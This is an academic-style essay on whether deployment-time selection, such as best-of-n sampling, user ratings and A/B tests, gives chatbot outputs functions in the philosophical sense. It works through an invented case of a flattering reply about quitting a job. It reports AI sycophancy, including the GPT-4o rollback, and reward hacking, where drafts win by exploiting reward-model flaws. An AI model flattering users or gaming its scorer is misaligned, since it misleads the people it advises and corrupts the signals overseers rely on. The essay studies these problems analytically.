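# Deployment-time selection and the functions of AI model outputs

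## How a trait gets a function, and how a chatbot's answer reaches its user

In the philosophy of biology, a thing's function is what it is for, as distinct from everything else it does. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only the pumping is their function. According to one family of theories, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths, 1999) describes this as the orthodox view, though it has rivals.

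AI language models have a somewhat similar history. Training repeatedly adjusts a model according to how its outputs score, and some philosophers have compared this with evolution. Selection continues after training. Software may pick one draft of an answer from several, users ask for a new answer or rate the one they got, and companies try two versions of a model on different users to see which does better. This report uses "deployment-time selection" to mean any choice among outputs or model versions made after training has ended. Philosophers who write about functions in AI have mostly looked at training, so whether these later choices give anything a function is still largely an open question.

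Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should quit her job tomorrow, with no plan for what comes next. The system drafts four replies out of her sight. Three mention that she will still have to pay rent, and the fourth praises her courage and tells her that quitting is the right decision. A reward model, which is a model trained to predict how highly people would rate a response, gives the fourth draft the top score, and the system sends it to her. She could press a button to generate a different answer, but she doesn't.

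Replies like this do occur. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives approval of quitting a job without a plan as an example of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts warrant. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people wanted advice about their own lives, and found sycophancy in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships.

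The top score is the less certain part of the invented case. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people had chosen between responses, the kind of data developers use to build reward models. In two of them, the preferred response was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by about 11 and 9 percentage points. In the third, the gap was 1.5 points. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the lean towards agreement was often largest where the user was right. So a reward model trained on such data might well have preferred one of the drafts about rent. In the invented case it did not, which is enough to raise the question of what function, if any, the flattery had.

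### Functions and lucky accidents

The philosopher Larry Wright started the modern debate in 1973 with a two-part definition. Saying that the function of X is Z means that X is there because it does Z, and that Z results from X's being there. Hearts, for example, are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their being there.

Godfrey-Smith (1993) explains in *Functions* why nobody had defended such a seemingly simple formula earlier. Philosophers of the 1960s took explanation to be a kind of inference. On that view, the heart's function could explain why hearts exist only if one could deduce their existence from it, and one can't. On Wright's looser view, an explanation cites whatever rules out certain alternatives or makes them less likely. This view fits the four drafts rather well. The reward score explains why the woman read the admiring reply and not one of the others,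 though not how that reply came to be among the drafts.

The word "because" in Wright's formula separates a function from a lucky benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives the example of noses, which support glasses but are not there for that reason. *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (Griffiths, 1993) describes a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe, which may act as a one-way valve, though this does not explain why it is there. The valves in human veins, however, are there because they act as one-way valves.

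If the system had written only one draft and sent it without scoring it, and the woman had happened to feel better, her feeling better would have been a lucky benefit as far as that delivery is concerned. In the original case, something about the draft caused the system to deliver it, but it remains to be shown that this was flattery.

Wright's formula is also too broad. Godfrey-Smith adapts a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse in which a small rock holds up a larger one in a fast stream. Without the larger rock's weight, the current would wash the small one away. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger one, so by the formula its function is to hold up the larger rock, which seems absurd. Wright later conceded another case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* recounts. A man grips a pole, the grip lets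 an electric current run through him, and the current stops him from letting go. By the original formula, the function of his grip is to let the current through.

The usual solution is to require selection. A selected-effects function is an effect of a trait that explains, through past selection, why the trait is there now. Ruth Millikan, one of the main developers of this approach, also required that the thing belong to a lineage, in which later items are copies of earlier ones. Rocks have no descendants, so the stream example is no longer a problem. Godfrey-Smith accepts the lineage requirement for biology but admits that it fits badly with functions that an individual acquires by learning, where it is hard to find any lineage. A draft reply presents much the same difficulty, because it leaves no offspring, at least in any obvious sense.

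Two features of the theory matter for chatbots even while that difficulty is unresolved. The first is that a thing can have a function it fails to perform. Sterelny and Griffiths mention the polar bear in a concrete enclosure, whose white coat has the function of camouflage but makes it conspicuous. Similarly, if flattering replies as a kind had the function of pleasing people, a flattering reply that irritated its reader would still have that function.

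The other feature is that something can have a function that no designer had in mind. Griffiths argues that this is true even of artifacts, because their makers' intentions explain only some of their functions. In a society that improves its tools by trial and error, people try several shapes, and one works better because it happens to balance the tool. They copy that shape more than the rest until it becomes the norm, perhaps without realising that balance was the reason. Balancing the tool is still the shape's function. So OpenAI's disapproval of flattery in its published guidelines does not by itself show that its chatbot's flattery has no function.

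### Why the date of selection matters

Sterelny and Griffiths call the human appendix "an adaptation that is not adaptive." In their account, it evolved in distant ancestors to house bacteria that break down cellulose, which people no longer need to digest. Biologists would call it a vestige, a trait that has lost a function because selection for that effect has lapsed. If selection at any date could fix a present function, the appendix would still be for digesting plants. Emu wings are also vestiges, since selection once favoured the forelimbs of the emu's ancestors for flight.

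To account for vestiges, Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith each proposed a modern-history theory, also called a recency theory, on which only recent selection determines what a trait is for now. Versions of the theory differ on how recent the selection must be. They share the idea that a function should explain why a trait is still around, which may not be why it first spread. For example, feathers may have spread because they kept animals warm, and stayed because they helped them fly.

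The appendix may be a poor example of a vestige. In *Childhood appendectomy is linked with higher digestive, respiratory, and genitourinary disease risk*, Byars, Stearns and Boomsma (2026) used Danish health registers covering about 1.1 million children and found that those who lost the appendix before age 12 later had higher rates of most of the diseases examined. They take this as support for a role in immunity and digestion. The data are observational, and a present benefit is not enough to establish a function in the selected-effects sense. Still, an organ can be a vestige with respect to digesting cellulose and be useful in some other way. Griffiths allows for this, because on his account a trait is a vestige relative to a particular past function.

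A chatbot's training may end in the spring, and selection among its outputs and versions may continue until the company retires the model. On a theory in which recent selection displaces older selection, the function of a given sentence could therefore change within months, such as between April and December.

### From training to the delivered answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes how pretraining, the first phase of training, adjusts these weights. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights to make that token more probable in that context.

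A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the procedure changes the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. When the ratings derive from human preferences, this phase is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

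*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its part in reducing prediction error during training, just as natural selection fixes the function of an evolved structure. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes pretraining, which does not penalise a false sentence if its words were probable, from RLHF, which does penalise answers for what they mean. On this view, a model fresh from pretraining has the function of predicting the next token, and a tuned model can also acquire the function of giving appropriate answers, including true ones.

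This division is plausible, but it assumes that raters reward appropriateness. If they sometimes reward agreement instead, RLHF could just as well give a model the function of agreeing. The admiring reply may therefore already have had a function from training before any reward model compared it with other drafts.

When training ends, the company freezes the weights, so every user of that version uses the same weights. The same question can still get different replies because of sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a small program called the sampler picks one at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

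A system can choose between drafts before the user sees any of them, as in the case of the four drafts. In this method, called best-of-n sampling, the system draws n responses to one prompt and delivers the one that the reward model scores highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the practice raises the rate of any undesirable behaviour that is over-represented among the highest-scoring drafts. For many chatbot answers, though, the system generates only one draft and delivers it.

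Users choose too. They can discard an answer by asking for another, pick between two shown side by side, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which Anthropic places under every response on its website. The woman may also have made a choice by not pressing the regenerate button.

Finally, companies choose among whole versions of a model. In an A/B test, a company serves two versions to different users at the same time and compares how they behave. OpenAI runs such tests on a small share of users before a launch and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025, an update to its GPT-4o model did well with these users, although some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI released the update, found it markedly sycophantic, and began restoring the earlier version within days.

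None of these choices changes the model's weights, so selecting the admiring draft doesn't make the model more likely to write another like it. That changes only if someone uses the record of the choice in training, as OpenAI did when it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal for that same update. The process of comparing drafts can look identical in both settings. To prepare training material on relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each scenario and had a separate copy grade them, much as a reward model grades drafts for delivery. But Anthropic's comparison served to shape a future model, while the one in the woman's case served only to determine which text she would read.

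### What hangs on it for honesty

A lie, as ordinarily understood, requires a speaker who means to mislead, and it is hard to establish whether a language model means anything by its words. Biology has a way to describe misleading signals without referring to intentions. A harmless insect's yellow stripes fool predators into treating it as dangerous, and Griffiths counts this as the stripes' function because fooling predators kept the stripes in the population, even though the insect intends nothing. Misleading is called functional deception when it is the function of a signal or behaviour, whether or not anyone intends it.

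Griffiths adds a case closer to the chatbot, in which pigeon breeders favour long tails because they wrongly believe that a long tail makes a bird fly faster. The tail's function as the breeders' artifact is speed, but its function as a product of the actual selection is to fool breeders into thinking it useful. Raters and reward models could likewise favour a reply because it sounds like good advice, even when it isn't.

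Whether the chatbot's answer to the woman malfunctioned depends on which selection process gave it its function. If that process was a phase of training that rewarded true and appropriate replies, the answer malfunctioned, because replies of its kind are meant to be truthful. If it was a later choice that favoured replies for making bad plans sound good, the answer did what it was for, and misleading her was part of that. A milder possibility is that selection favoured such replies for being pleasant to read, in which case the false impression was a side effect.

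Deciding between these descriptions takes four judgements, each of which depends on the one before. The first is whether picking a draft, keeping an answer or retaining a model version counts as selection in the sense the theories require, given that nothing need be copied. If it does, the second is which thing has the function: this one reply, flattering replies as a recurring kind, the model version, or the model together with its sampler. The third is which selection of that bearer was the most recent, and whether it displaces any function the bearer already had from training. The fourth is which effect the bearer was selected for. The admiring draft may also have been the shortest of the four, or the warmest, and the reward model's choice gives the flattery a function only if it was the flattery that raised the score.

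## What a process must do to count as selection

The chatbot system sent the woman its fourth draft and dropped the other three, which did not require copying anything. Philosophers who explain functions by selection disagree about whether keeping one thing and dropping others could be enough to give it a function. On the traditional theory, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, a thing gets its function from the earlier things it was copied from. Justin Garson defends a wider theory, on which a thing can also get a function by outlasting its rivals, without any copying. Neither was writing about chatbots, so applying their theories to the four drafts requires some steps they did not take themselves.

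### Descent by copying

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a rough version of her definition. An item has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and exists partly because they did F. A heart has the function of pumping blood because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped spread the genes that build hearts. Millikan adds a second way to get a function, for things that are not copies but come from a device with its own function.

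Millikan accepts an odd consequence of the definition. If scattered molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of you, the double's heart would pump blood, but pumping would not be its function, because the heart is not a copy of anything and no device with a function produced it. She compares such a heart to fool's gold, which people can easily mistake for gold. Similarly, two chatbot replies could match word for word and still differ in function if one came out of a selection process and the other did not.

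As Roloff (2023) explains in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks*, B is a reproduction, or copy, of A if B resembles A in some respect because of A, so that a difference in A would have made a difference in B. A photocopy reproduces the marks on the front of the original page but not the thickness of its paper. A child's left arm is not a copy of a parent's, because the child would still have been born with two arms if both parents had lost their left arms in childhood. Genes are copied, and the theory includes arms and hearts as things that copied genes have the function of building.

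The woman's four drafts resemble each other because the same weights produced them all, but they are not copies of one another in this sense. If the first had been ruder, the fourth would not have changed.

Requiring copies rules out Boorse's stone in the stream but is not enough by itself. Roloff repeats an example of Millikan's in which the earth's position and velocity last year led to the same position and velocity this year. If the earth had been somewhere else then, it would be somewhere else now. So the orbit reproduces itself in Millikan's sense, but nobody thinks it has a function. Millikan therefore requires selection as well. Ancestors with a certain feature must have done F more often than rivals without it, and this difference must help to explain why their kind spread or why the present item exists.

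Godfrey-Smith's worry about learned functions comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's work. Dretske held that an inner state comes to control a movement because it indicates some condition in the world.

### Functions that come from a producer

Millikan's second route allows new things to have functions. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* explains it with Millikan's example of a chameleon, assuming for the sake of argument that chameleons change colour to hide. A mechanism in the skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. On an unusual background, the skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever shown. Natural selection never favoured that particular pattern, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal, because the mechanism has the function of hiding the animal by making such patterns.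 The pattern's function is called a derived function, and it requires a history of selection only for the mechanism.

A chatbot's reply looks like a good candidate for a derived function, but one that would come from training. If training gave the model the function of pleasing people by writing replies they like, then every reply it writes has the derived function of pleasing someone, even if its wording is new. All four of the woman's drafts would have this function, including the three she never saw, so the choice among them would have added nothing.

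The delivery system might also be a source of derived functions. Its developers built it to send people the replies they would rate most highly, and the reply it sends might inherit that purpose. But the scoring program did not write the reply, so one would have to treat the model and the scoring program as a single device that produces delivered replies. That seems reasonable, but it is a choice about where to draw the boundary. Even then, the function would derive from the developers' purpose. Choosing among the drafts would be how the system performs its function, just as changing colour is how a chameleon's skin performs its function.

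So on the traditional theory, choosing among outputs creates a new function of its own only if copying comes into it somewhere.

### Lasting longer than the rest

In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) objects that nobody has given a convincing argument for the copying requirement. He defines a function of a trait as an activity that caused either the trait's differential reproduction or its differential retention in a population. Differential retention means that one item lasts longer than others in its population because of something it does.

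His main examples come from the brain. Neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, have no offspring, but some last longer than others because of their size, shape or connections. Garson thinks a neuron gains a new function when it outlasts another through some characteristic activity.

Roloff retells a simpler case from Garson's 2019 book. An octopus has a neuron that fires at the sight of a crab and connects to two others, one that causes attack and one that causes retreat. The two connections, or synapses, are equally strong, so the octopus is as likely to attack as to retreat. It attacks, the crab fights back, and the pain triggers a mechanism that inhibits the attack synapse. From then on, the octopus will probably retreat from crabs. On Garson's theory, the remaining synapse now has the function of causing retreat, because that effect led to its retention.

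Garson argues that the wider theory meets the same needs that lead philosophers to accept the traditional one. Both separate functions from lucky benefits, explain why a trait is there, and allow for malfunction. For example, on the wider theory the octopus's synapse is there because it causes retreat, and if it later stops causing retreat, it is malfunctioning. Garson concludes that we should drop the traditional theory's extra restriction because it adds nothing.

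Strictly, the octopus example does not fit the definition until the octopus has retreated a few times and kept the synapse for that reason. When the pain came, the synapse for retreat had not yet caused any retreating. It survived because the competing synapse had done badly. The chatbot's reply to the woman has the same problem, since it had received a high score when the system chose it but had not yet pleased her or anyone else.

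Defenders of the traditional theory have answered Garson in two ways. Brandon Conley argues that the theory can already account for the brain through derived functions. The mechanism that prunes synapses evolved to leave the brain with useful ones, so the synapses it leaves have functions derived from its own. Garson accepts that this would work but finds it roundabout. Roloff argues that functions from mere persistence explain less than functions from copying, and are a marginal case at best. He adds that an item can have such a function only if the item itself has gone through several rounds of selection. A draft that wins a single comparison and is never compared again would fail that test.

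Learning by trial and error falls somewhere between the two theories. A pigeon pecks at various things, finds that pecking a button brings food, and pecks the button more and more. Millikan treats each peck as a copy of earlier ones. Garson thinks it may be better to say that the pigeon keeps one disposition and loses others. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, suggests three necessary conditions for calling B a copy of A: they share some properties, A causes B to exist, and B would have lacked some of the shared properties if A had lacked them. These conditions are not sufficient. If last week's food gave someone the energy to find this week's, the two meet all three conditions, but this week's food is not a copy of last week's.

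The pigeon is a difficult case because one peck may not cause the next. Both may come from the same inner state, just as two red blood cells come from the same bone marrow without either being a copy of the other. But a mother's heart does not directly cause her daughter's heart either, and any theory of function has to count those as one lineage. Kingsbury therefore leaves the question open and asks anyone who claims that a process is selection to say exactly what reproduces in it. This is hard to do for chatbots, because the same frozen weights produce two flattering replies to different users, which makes the replies look more like blood cells than hearts.

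### Rocks on a beach

Kingsbury also supplies the standard test for Garson's theory. Waves grind the soft rocks on a beach into sand faster than the hard ones, until mostly hard rocks are left. If retention is enough to give a trait a function, the function of the rocks' hardness seems to be resisting erosion, and a hard rock that crumbled early would be malfunctioning. Kingsbury calls this process one-shot sorting and says it gives nothing a function, because the rocks do not go through repeated cycles of copying. Hardness could have a function if rocks had offspring that inherited it and hard rocks had more offspring.

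Garson agrees that the rocks have no functions but gives a different reason. Selection takes place in a population, and at first he held that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing. He thought rocks on a beach don't meet this condition, because a rock erodes no faster when the rock beside it is hard. But the philosopher Karen Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile rub against each other when waves hit them, and the harder ones wear down the softer. Garson replied that each member of a population must interact with many others, while a rock in a pile touches only its neighbours. His critics then described cases in which the rocks mix. Peter Schulte imagined a rockfall, Conley imagined a rock tumbler, and Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, described stones so small that every wave lifts and mixes them.

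Bourrat's more basic criticism is that biologists have no agreed definition of a population, so Garson's choice of one is as arbitrary as the copying requirement he wants to remove. Many biologists speak of selection even where individuals do not affect each other. For example, when two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster becomes more common without hindering the other. Bourrat would rather accept that the hardness of the rocks has a function, though a weak and uninteresting one. Without multiplication, a useful change cannot spread and become the basis for further changes, so the process cannot produce anything as complex as an eye. He suggests measuring how much adaptation a process produces and treating functions as a matter of degree.

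Garson replied in 2024 that biologists do not describe rocks as malfunctioning, and that a theory meant to capture their idea of function should not either. He admits that his earlier definition of a population was too broad. He now defines a population as a collection of individuals of the same type that use some common resources, and that affect one another's prospects because each one's use helps or hinders the others' use. He adapts this from Schulte, who required members of a population to compete, as two mice do when they run for the same food pellet. Garson adds cooperation, since animals can also help each other to reach water. Rocks in a tumbler damage each other but do not use any resources, so they are not a population under this definition.

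The new definition deals with the rocks but has some difficulty with the bacteria. Neither strain reduces the broth available to the other, so, read literally, the definition does not count them as a population, and dividing faster cannot have a function. Yet the faster strain spread by copying, so dividing faster should have a function under the traditional theory, and Garson says that his theory recognises every function the traditional theory does.

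Requiring copying again would not exclude the odd cases either. Garson cites one from the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner, in which a machine duplicates any ball bearing that falls into certain gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so smoothness spreads by copying, but few people would say that it has a function. If copying isn't clearly necessary and requiring it doesn't exclude such cases, it is hard to rule out the four drafts just because nothing copied them.

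By Garson's own criteria, the drafts are also a better case of selection than the rocks. The system was going to deliver only one reply, so delivering the fourth draft kept the others out. This scarcity made the drafts' prospects depend on one another, though a draft may not use a place in a conversation the way a mouse uses a pellet.

### Price's definition and the two kinds of selection

The word "selection" has a much broader definition, from George Price, that leaves out functions. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) describes it in terms of two sets. The things in the first set differ in some property. The members of the second, later set correspond to members of the first, for example because they are the same things, or copies or offspring of them. Selection has taken place if the amounts in the later set depend non-randomly on the property that things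 had in the earlier one.

By this definition, the rocks on the beach undergo selection while the waves keep grinding them. The four drafts do too, if something about them caused the system's choice. The definition determines whether the word "selection" applies, but someone who holds that functions require copying can accept it and still deny that the drafts have functions.

Hodgson and Knudsen divide selection into two kinds. In subset selection, a process keeps some members of a set and discards the rest, without copying any. A wolverine that kills the slowest reindeer in a herd raises the herd's average speed this way. A market in which badly run firms go bankrupt also performs subset selection. In generative selection, the survivors have offspring that resemble them imperfectly, and the differences supply new variants for the next round.

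Subset selection uses up variation because each round leaves fewer members. It stops when one or none remains, unless a separate process supplies new ones. Best-of-n sampling is subset selection, and it uses up its variation in one round. When the woman asks her next question, the model writes new drafts from the same weights. Hodgson and Knudsen leave aside subset selection among stones, furniture and books, although Price's definition covers it. A draft reply is more like a book than a reindeer, so their account applies to it only by extension.

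### The Price equation on four drafts

Price also gave his definition a mathematical form, which Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes as follows:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the amount of some property that an item has, and Δz̄ is the change in the average of z from the earlier set to the later one. An item's fitness, w, is its share of the later set divided by its share of the earlier one. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness with the property, measures selection. It is positive if items with more of the property tend to have higher fitness. The last term, the average of w times Δz, measures what Gardner calls transmission. In that term, Δz is any change in z within the item itself or between a parent and its offspring.

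Suppose the woman's four drafts contained different numbers of compliments and words. The figures are invented.

| Draft | Compliments (z) | Words | Share before | Share after | Fitness (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 120 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 110 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 1/4 | 1 | 4 |

The drafts have 2 compliments on average, and the delivered reply has 4, so the average rises by 2. The equation gives the same result. The average of each draft's fitness times its compliments is (0 + 0 + 0 + 16) / 4 = 4, and the average fitness times the average number of compliments is 1 × 2 = 2. The covariance is the difference, 4 − 2 = 2. The transmission term is zero because the system delivered the draft unchanged, so selection accounts for the whole rise.

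If another program had cut one compliment from the chosen draft, Δz for that draft would have been −1. The transmission term would have been 4 × (−1) / 4 = −1, and the average would have risen by only 1.

When only one item survives, the covariance is the difference between the survivor's value and the average, so it is almost never zero. It would have been 2 even if the system had picked the fourth draft by rolling a die. Gardner explains that such chance effects can be removed by using each item's expected fitness before the outcome is known. With a fair die, each draft has a one in four chance of being the whole of the later set, so each has an expected fitness of 1 and the covariance is zero. One delivered reply therefore cannot show that selection took place. Showing that requires knowing how the system chooses or watching it choose many times.

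Some critics have compared the equation to the footballer's remark that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner agrees that it does not predict anything, since it follows from the definitions alone. He thinks it is valuable because it defines selection exactly.

### Selection of and selection for

In the same example, the covariance for word count is 70 − 100 = −30, so by the equation there was selection towards brevity as well as towards compliments. Possibly only one of these traits, or neither, affected the score. A covariance cannot show whether a trait affected the score, and theories of function depend on that distinction.

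In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to explain the difference between "selection of" and "selection for". The toy is a closed tube divided into levels by discs, with holes that get smaller towards the bottom. It contains balls of different sizes, and all the balls of one size have the same colour. When a child shakes the tube, the smallest balls, which happen to be green, fall to the bottom. There is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because the small balls would fall just as far if they were painted red.

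Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, applies the distinction to polar bears' coats, which are both warm and heavy. The bears with warm coats were the ones with heavy coats, so both properties were equally correlated with survival and reproduction. Only the warmth helped the bears survive and reproduce. There was therefore selection for warm coats but only selection of heavy ones, so the coat's function is to keep the bear warm, not to weigh it down.

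Buller adds that the competitors must face a common environment. If one person lifts a chair and another fails to lift an identical chair that is bolted to the floor, we can't tell who is stronger. The four drafts meet this condition because they answered the same question and the same reward model scored them. Replies to two different users might not meet it, since one could get a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down because of what the users had asked.

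To test whether compliments raised the fourth draft's score, a developer can remove them, keep the draft's length as close as possible to the original, and have the reward model score it again. Nobody can run a similar test on ancestral polar bears by giving them a coat that is warm but light and seeing how they fare.

### What could have the function

The thing that a process selects is often not the thing that gets the function. Predators and biting flies act on whole zebras, but the function of deterring flies belongs to the stripes. In a deployed chatbot system, at least four things could be the bearer of a function:

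- a single output, such as the reply the woman read
- a recurring kind of output, such as replies that praise people for risky plans
- a model version, meaning one fixed set of weights
- the model together with its sampler, since the same weights can produce a different mix of replies when the sampler's settings change

A single output is the most obvious candidate for having a function, but probably the weakest. It is not a copy, so on Millikan's theory it can have only a derived function. To have a function on Garson's theory, it must have outlasted its rivals because of an effect it had, and on Roloff's reading this must have happened more than once.

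A recurring kind fits better with what function statements explain. Garson argues that when biologists say what stripes are for, they are explaining why zebras in general have stripes, not why one particular zebra, Amadi, has them, which depends on Amadi's genes and development. Similarly, choosing among drafts cannot explain why the model wrote a flattering sentence, but it can help explain why flattering replies make up the share they do of everything users read. That share need not be large. Garson mentions a form of the ruff, a wading bird, in which the male looks like a female. Only about 1% of males have this form, yet its features still have functions. So flattering replies could have a function even if most of a chatbot's replies do not flatter anyone. The harder problem for a recurring kind, which Kingsbury raises, is that delivering one flattering reply does not by itself cause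 the model to write the next.

A model version is the only one of the four that plainly gets copied. A company can install the same weights on many machines, and if the original file had been different, the copies would have been different too. They therefore count as reproductions in Millikan's sense, as photocopies do. This copying is selection only if the company made or kept the copies because of something earlier copies did. The same is largely true of the model together with its sampler, if the company copies the sampler's settings along with the weights. That combination may be the better candidate when the effect in question depends on both the model and the sampler.

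### A checklist

Each practice in a deployed system raises the same five questions:

- Variation: did the items differ from one another when the choice took place?
- Effect: did something that an item did cause it to fare better than the others, or did that effect merely accompany the real cause?
- Copying or retention: did the process make more items like the successful one, or only keep that one and drop the rest?
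- Population: did the items face the same conditions, and did one item's success affect the chances of the others?
- Bearer: which thing had the effect, and is it the same thing that the process copied or kept?

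## Best-of-n sampling against a reward model

The invented chatbot that drafted four replies about quitting a job used best-of-n sampling, with n equal to 4. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe this as a simple and popular method that performs well. It has four steps:

1. The system passes the user's message to the language model, along with any earlier conversation.
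2. The model writes n responses. Each comes from a separate run of the sampler, so no draft affects any other.
3. The reward model takes the message together with each response in turn and returns a score.
4. The system delivers the response with the highest score and discards the rest.

### Products that compare drafts

Developers use best-of-n in training. Meta, for example, fine-tuned its Llama 2 model on the highest-scoring responses, as Beirami and colleagues mention. It is less clear which chatbots use best-of-n to choose the answers people receive.

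Google sells a mode called Deep Think to subscribers on its most expensive plan. Google wrote in August 2025 that the mode lets Gemini "generate many ideas at once and consider them simultaneously", and even revise or combine them (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*). An answer that combines several ideas is not the winner of a best-of-n comparison, because it was not among the drafts. Google offers a later version to developers as well as subscribers (*Gemini 3 Deep Think*).

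OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking using "parallel test time compute", meaning extra computation that runs side by side while the model answers.

Neither company's description specifies the number of drafts or whether a reward model picks the answer. Whether a particular chatbot delivers the draft with the highest reward score is therefore largely guesswork, and the conclusions below apply only to chatbots that do.

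### How much difference the filter makes

A draft's percentile, u, is the chance that another draft from the same model, replying to the woman's message, would score no higher. A single draft is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so it falls below percentile u with probability u. The highest-scoring of n drafts falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ.

From this, Beirami and colleagues derive the exact chance that a particular response y wins:

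P(y wins) = F(y)ⁿ − G(y)ⁿ

Here F(y) is the chance that a single draft scores no higher than y, and G(y) is the chance that it scores lower. The formula assumes that no two responses have the same score. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change the result.

On average, the winner of n drafts ranks at percentile n/(n+1), which is 80% for four drafts. If a fifth draft were drawn, each of the five would be equally likely to be the best, so the fifth would beat the winner of the first four only one time in five. Beirami and colleagues prove that the winner beats a fresh draft at most n/(n+1) of the time, and ties lower this rate.

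Engineers also want to know how far filtering moves the delivered replies from what the model would have produced on its own. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over delivered replies, of

log [P(y wins) / P(the model writes y)]

The divergence is zero if filtering changes nothing. When every individual response is very improbable, the ratio in the brackets is close to n·u^(n−1). Its logarithm is log n + (n−1) log u. Among winners log u averages −1/n, so the divergence comes to

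log n − (n−1)/n

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which many papers had given as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two possible replies, each equally likely. Filtering can at most deliver the better one every time, which doubles its chance. The divergence can therefore never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is more accurate for long replies, because a model rarely writes the same long reply twice.

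A small bias in the reward model can have a large effect on what people read. Suppose that 5% of a model's drafts flatter the user, and that the reward model always scores a flattering draft above an unflattering one. It will then pick an unflattering draft only if none of the drafts flatter. With 16 drafts, this happens with probability 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%, so the user gets a flattering reply about 56% of the time.

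| Drafts (n) | Flattering winner | Winner's average percentile | Divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 56% | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 96% | 98% | 3.17 |

The model's weights are the same in every row, so a seventeenth draft would still have a 5% chance of flattering.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a general formula for such shifts, in which the change in a trait's frequency equals n times the covariance between the trait and u^(n−1). This is a form of Price's equation, where n·u^(n−1) is a draft's expected fitness and the transmission term is again zero. In the example with 16 drafts, a flattering draft has an expected fitness of 0.56/0.05, or about 11, and an unflattering one has 0.44/0.95, or about 0.46.

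In the formula, the covariance is zero if every draft has a trait or none does, so filtering has no effect on that trait. In the extreme case, a developer sets the sampler to always pick the most probable token. All 16 drafts are then identical, and it makes no difference which one the system chooses.

### High scores and good answers

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so best-of-n sampling, which picks the draft with the highest score, tends to favour drafts the model overrates. Engineers call it reward hacking when an output scores well because of flaws in the reward model instead of real quality. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

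In one of their experiments, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the score match the true quality except at the top of the range, where quality fell as the score rose. As n increased, the quality of the winner improved at first and then got worse. As in the flattery example, a larger n makes the winner more likely to come from the drafts the scorer is wrong about. If a scorer is wrong about only the top 5% of drafts, the winner of 16 drafts comes from that 5% just over half the time, and the winner of 50 comes from it 92% of the time.

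They also ran a more realistic test, training small reward models to imitate a larger one that stood in for human judgement. Some of these runs showed the same rise and fall. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality can change direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Accuracy can fall steeply when a reward model chooses among many drafts. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 drafts for each problem, all with known answers, and used a reward model called OASST to pick one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 drafts. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

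Yu and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the score of any draft that was unlike the model's typical answers. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K was still 81.1% at 512 drafts. On BigBench-Hard, choosing by the penalty alone gave the highest accuracy, 22.1%, and including the reward model's scores lowered it.

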